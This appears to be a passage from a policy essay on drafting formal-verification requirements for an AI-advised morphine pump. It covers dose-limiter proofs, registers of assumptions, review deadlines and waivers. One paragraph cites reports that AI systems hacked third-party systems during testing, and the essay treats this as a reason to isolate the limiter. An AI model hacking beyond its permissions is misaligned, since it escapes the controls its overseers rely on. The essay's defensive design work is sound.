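Covering the whole pump sounds the most responsible, because patients depend on all of it, but you will then need rules for its screen, alarms and wireless link. The Orange Book also rated complete systems, against preset packages of functions and assurance. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a blog post for the book's thirtieth anniversary, calls the packages well thought out but says they fitted other kinds of product badly. If suppliers start asking how the screen rules apply to a pump without a screen, your requirement covers too much.

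Nobody can prove much about the AI system itself, which is the newest source of risk. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current methods can't give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave. It describes formal verification as more suitable for AI-written code and for the software that surrounds or contains an AI system.

That leaves the limiter, which might be 50 lines long. With such a narrow choice, every proof could succeed and patients could still be harmed. The 1991 British standard carried the same risk because it left the search for hazards to a companion standard. If incident reports show that the limiter worked correctly in most of the accidents, you chose the wrong component.

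The limiter also does not protect people if the AI system can reach the motor another way. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) describes disclosures that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had hacked third-party systems during testing. The rule therefore also needs to cover the code that separates the limiter from everything else.

### Which property?

"At most 10 mg an hour" sounds exact (the figure is invented). But a program could count from the start of each clock hour, give 10 mg between 10:50 and 11:00, and give another 10 mg by 11:10. You mean 10 mg in *any* 60 consecutive minutes. With a second limit of 1 mg in any one minute, the limiter's rule is:

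    S    = total given in the last 59 minutes, in mg
    dose = max(0, min(request, 1, 10 − S))

If the pump has given 9.2 mg and the AI system requests 2 mg, the pump gives 0.8 mg.

The proof is by induction, as it was for the centrifuge door. A new patient has no recorded doses, so the limit holds at the start. If the limit has held so far, the last 60 minutes contain at most 10 mg, and so do the last 59, because no dose is negative. The new dose is at most 10 − S, so the new total is at most 10.

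The condition "no dose is negative" depends on the max(0, …) in the rule. Suppose a programmer leaves it out and the AI system requests −5 mg. The pump can't take morphine back out of the patient, but the limiter would subtract 5 mg from its running total and later allow 5 mg too much.

A limiter that always gives a dose of zero also satisfies the upper limit, but it leaves the patient in pain. You therefore need a second property, that the pump gives exactly the requested dose whenever the request is within both limits.

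The Orange Book's mistake was to fix one property, secrecy, that few buyers needed. A ministry could avoid this by letting each supplier propose a property from its own hazard analysis, but some will propose whatever is easiest to prove. If the ministry writes the property, suppliers compete on equal terms, but the dose limit may be wrong for a burns ward. One compromise is for the ministry to fix the form of the property and the hospital's pharmacist to set the numbers. If nurses keep finding ways round the dose limiter, either the numbers or the property is wrong.

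### Design proof or code proof?

Class A1 required only a proof about the design, and on the Autodin II network the team ended up writing the specification from the code. You can detect this practice in a supplier's version history, because the specification will keep changing shortly after the code does.

In *The Future of Safety for SaMD*, Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for a firm that sells formal verification, want makers of insulin pumps and artificial organs to use it. They recommend writing each unit's specification into its source code and proving that the code meets it, as Praxis did with SPARK, so there is no separate model that could differ from the code. They recommend design models for problems that involve several units, such as handing control to a backup processor, because a tool can explore every possible order of events in the model.

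Proving 50 lines of code is affordable, so the requirement should include a code proof for the limiter. If the pump has a backup processor, a design proof of the handover is also worth having.

You could instead leave the method open, as the reissued Def Stan 00-55 does. That suits a ministry that buys many kinds of equipment, but a supplier could then meet your rule without a formal proof.

The worst option is a clause that requires only "formal methods", because a supplier could comply by formally specifying something trivial, such as the beep of an alarm. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a chapter on safety-related software, observes that requirements on software focus mostly on how people develop it and less on the properties of the result. The clause should state what must be proved and leave the choice of notation and tool to the supplier.

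### Which assumptions must the supplier declare?

The limiter calculates the dose in milligrams from the volume the motor pumps and the drug concentration the pump expects. If a nurse loads a bag five times that strong, the patient receives 50 mg when the limiter has permitted 10 mg, even though the proof is still valid.

Malhotra and colleagues recommend a register of assumptions, with monitors that watch the doubtful ones while the device is in use. For the pump, part of it might look like this:

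| Assumption | If it is false | How to detect this |
|---|---|---|
| The bag holds 1 mg per millilitre | The patient gets a multiple of the limit | The pump scans a barcode on the bag |
| The record of past doses survives a power cut | The count restarts at zero, allowing up to 20 mg in an hour | The pump won't restart without the record |
| One turn of the motor moves a known volume | Every dose is wrong by the same proportion | A flow sensor |
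| The patient gets no other opioid | The drugs add up | Only the ward staff can check |

Buyers could easily miss the conditions attached to Windows NT's C2 rating. Assumptions in a long register are just as easy to miss, and a long register also lets a supplier blame the hospital for almost anything, but a short one hides risks. Requiring a named person for each assumption should discourage padding, and a visit to a few wards will show whether those people know they are responsible.

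### Who checks?

The American centre ran short of evaluators, and the British ministry left the checking to each project.

A small program can check a machine-readable proof in minutes without relying on anyone's judgement, so people need to judge only the hazard analysis, the property and the assumptions. The survey *SoK* (2026) supports this division of work. It argues that formal methods can produce machine-checkable evidence of compliance with a precisely stated technical obligation, but can't replace evidence about organisations, procedures and human oversight. It also cites studies that found AI audits inconsistent and technically shallow.

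Government staff will be more consistent in the part of the evaluation that people carry out, but private auditors can take on more work. An agency that uses auditors should send the same evidence to two of them every year and compare their answers. If it uses government staff instead, it should track the length of their official interpretations, because once these are longer than the rule, suppliers are complying with requirements that the rule's drafters didn't write.

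### How long may checking take?

Some Orange Book products went out of date during evaluation, and AI developers would tolerate such delays even less. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, set up a voluntary review framework for frontier AI models, which Liu (2026) calls the first at the federal level. The government asks for up to 30 days of access, down from 90, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). The same article cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's major releases at 49 days in 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. A 90-day review would therefore last longer than the typical gap between releases.

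People disagree about whether governments should review models before release at all. Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* quotes Daniel Castro, of a technology policy think tank, who warns that such oversight could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington", and Janet Vestal Kelly, of a conservative advocacy group, who welcomed the vetting. Carvao thinks testing helps when it is narrow, expert-led and fast, but is risky without legal limits, clear standards, timelines and a right of appeal.

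For a 50-line limiter, 30 days is generous. You then have to decide what happens if the reviewers haven't reached a decision by the deadline. For a device that can kill, automatic refusal is a better default than automatic approval because it protects the patient rather than the supplier, provided that the supplier can appeal. If your reviewers make most of their decisions on the last day, they have too much to read or there are too few of them.

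### What happens after an update?

Every new release of an A1 product needed a new evaluation. Malhotra and colleagues suggest repeating only the proofs that a change invalidates. On the pump:

| Change | What the supplier repeats |
|---|---|
| A new AI model | The tests of the advice; nothing about the limiter |
| The hospital lowers the limit from 10 mg to 8 mg | Nothing, if the supplier proved the property for any limits |
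| The limiter works in ten-second steps | The proof of the limiter and the review of its property |
| A new motor | The tests behind the assumption about volume |

The first row gives the main reason for putting the proof on the limiter. The property holds whatever the AI system requests, so it still holds when the model is replaced.

A pump maker may rent its AI model from another company, which can change the model without telling anyone. The rule should bind the pump maker, which can require notice of changes in its contract with that company. Urgent security repairs need an exception, such as permission to install the repair first and complete the proof within two weeks. Otherwise hospitals will have to either keep using a vulnerable pump or break the law by repairing it before the proof is done. A yearly count of the versions running on the wards would show how many hospitals use software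 that nobody has checked.

### Who may grant a waiver?

American officials waived their own security requirements, and the British ministry has apparently published no list of its waivers.

Someone must be able to grant a waiver, because a hospital in an epidemic may need whatever pumps are available. A project manager understands the case best but has a deadline to meet, while a senior safety official has no deadline but will be slower. I would be cautious about relying on either unless the waivers are published. A published waiver that identifies the unproved property and expires after a year gives suppliers who did the proofs some evidence to use in a complaint. I would also compare the number of waivers each quarter with the number of purchases that complied.

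### What does the supplier gain?

Honeywell gave up formal work after its first A1 rating because it expected few extra sales from a second. The risk for an AI proof requirement is that suppliers will likewise comply once and then stop.

The simplest reward is a sale. Lawfare's *Latest in Cybersecurity & Tech* summarises an argument that, although the June order disclaims any licensing mandate, federal purchasing can impose one anyway. A health ministry that buys most of a country's pumps could do the same if it is willing to turn down cheaper ones.

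Legal protection is another possibility. *NISTs Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) discusses an Ohio law that gives legal protection to businesses that adopt appropriate cybersecurity controls, such as the framework published by the US standards agency NIST. For the pump, the protection would have to be limited to the property proved. Otherwise, a supplier whose limiter worked perfectly could escape a claim about bad advice from its AI system.

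You could also pay for one verified limiter and give it to every pump maker. That would spread the cost of the proof over the whole market, but a mistake in the limiter's specification would then be in every pump.

### The clause on the limiter

With these choices made, the first requirement could read:

1. The supplier shall prove that, for every sequence of requests and any limits the hospital sets, the limiter's source code never commands a negative dose or a dose that breaks either limit, and commands exactly the requested dose when that dose breaks neither.
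2. The supplier shall prove that no other software can command the motor or alter the record of past doses.
3. The supplier shall submit these proofs in a form that the ministry's checker accepts, with its hazard analysis and a register of assumptions that names a person responsible for each.
4. The ministry shall decide within 30 days and give reasons for any refusal. The supplier may appeal.
5. After a change, the supplier shall repeat every proof that the change affects before a hospital installs the new version. For an urgent security repair, it may do so up to 14 days afterwards.
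6. Only the ministry's chief safety officer may grant a waiver. The ministry shall publish it, and it shall expire after a year.

The second clause is the hardest to meet, because it covers the operating system and the hardware as well as the limiter. A supplier could make it much easier to meet by putting the limiter on its own small processor.

### The clause on the AI system's advice

A requirement that "the AI system shall recommend the right dose" cannot be proved, because no formula defines the right dose. It depends on the patient's pain, weight, kidney function, other drugs and wishes, and two good doctors may disagree about it.

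You can state parts of it exactly, such as "give nothing if the patient takes fewer than eight breaths a minute". Rules like that can go in the limiter, where a supplier can prove they hold without knowing anything about the AI system. The clause on the advice covers the parts you can't state exactly.

For that remainder you can ask for statistical evidence. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes statistical certification for AI systems, because a regulator can't validate a neural network against strict requirements as it can ordinary deterministic code. Suppose you want confidence that serious errors occur in fewer than one case in 10,000. If the true rate were exactly that, the chance of seeing no errors in 30,000 independent cases would be:

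    (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 0.05

So 30,000 cases without a serious error would support the claim at the usual 95 percent level. If three clinicians each spend five minutes on a case, judging them takes 7,500 hours. With a new model every 49 days, that is about 56,000 hours a year, or the full-time work of more than 30 clinicians. For a target of one in 1,000, 3,000 cases and 750 hours are enough. You might therefore write:

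1. The supplier shall state which patients and wards the advice is for.
2. Before a hospital uses a new version of the AI model, the supplier shall test it on at least 3,000 cases from such wards that nobody used to train it. Three independent clinicians shall judge each case, and the supplier shall publish the number of serious errors.
3. The pump shall let a nurse refuse any dose, and shall record each refusal and each request that the limiter cuts.
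4. The supplier shall not describe the advice as proved or verified.

The two requirements protect patients against different events:

| Event | Clause on the limiter | Clause on the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system requests 2 mg when the limit leaves 0.8 mg | The pump gives 0.8 mg | The pump records the cut |
| The AI system requests 6 mg an hour for a frail patient who needs 1 mg | No protection | Such errors should be rare among patients like those in the test |
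| The AI system requests nothing for a patient in severe pain | No protection | As above, and the nurse may notice |
| An attacker controls the AI system and always requests the maximum | At most 10 mg in any hour | The test results no longer apply |
| A nurse loads a bag five times too strong | Up to 50 mg in an hour, unless a monitor catches it | No protection |

The attacker could still give the patient 240 mg in a day without breaking either limit. A daily limit would fix this and is easy to add and prove once somebody has thought of it.

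### Where the comparison with the defence mandates fails

Recent writers draw different lessons for AI from older rules. Baker, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, calls sixty years of setting computer security standards and testing against them "at best a partial success", and thinks the failures may show how AI standards will go wrong. Lipner presented the Orange Book as a cautionary tale for anyone seeking to mandate better cybersecurity. *Bounding the Black Box* is more hopeful, and argues from aviation's DO-178 rules for airborne software that regulators can set verifiable thresholds for very complex systems.

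These views conflict less than they seem to. Aviation's rules apply to deterministic code, which includes the limiter but not the advice, and regulators can enforce them by grounding aircraft. The Orange Book also covered ordinary code, but the government kept buying products without the rating.

Microsoft, which sells AI, commissioned Baker's study and seven others on fields such as aviation and medicine. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* reports that strict testing before release gives strong assurance but is slow to adapt, and that early design choices are hard to undo. That difficulty is a good reason to start with a narrow rule, since adding a property later is easier than withdrawing a whole scheme.

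The history is a poor guide in three respects, the first of which is speed. Digital spent nine years on a kernel that it never sold, and an AI developer may release dozens of models in that time. The old evaluations could not have kept up with that pace, so the defence record gives little evidence of how a rule would work if the proved part stayed the same while everything around it changed.

Proof may also become cheap if AI systems get much better at mathematics, as one reply under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* predicts. If so, the cost and shortage of specialists seen under the earlier mandates will matter less, but your reviewers could have too many proofs to check instead of too few. A supplier could submit 500 correct theorems about a limiter, none of which mentions a daily total, and somebody would have to notice the omission.

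A few very large developers build the most advanced AI systems. They could easily afford a proof that would have ruined a small vendor, and a ministry could assign a permanent reviewer to each. But Lipner concluded that even the US government was too small a market to change how vendors built their products, and a health ministry's pump order matters far less to a large AI developer. If only three companies supply the AI models for a country's pumps, refusing one could leave many hospitals without a replacement, so the pressure to grant waivers would be greater than in the 1980s. Pump makers are smaller and depend on hospitals for sales, which is another reason to place the duty on them.
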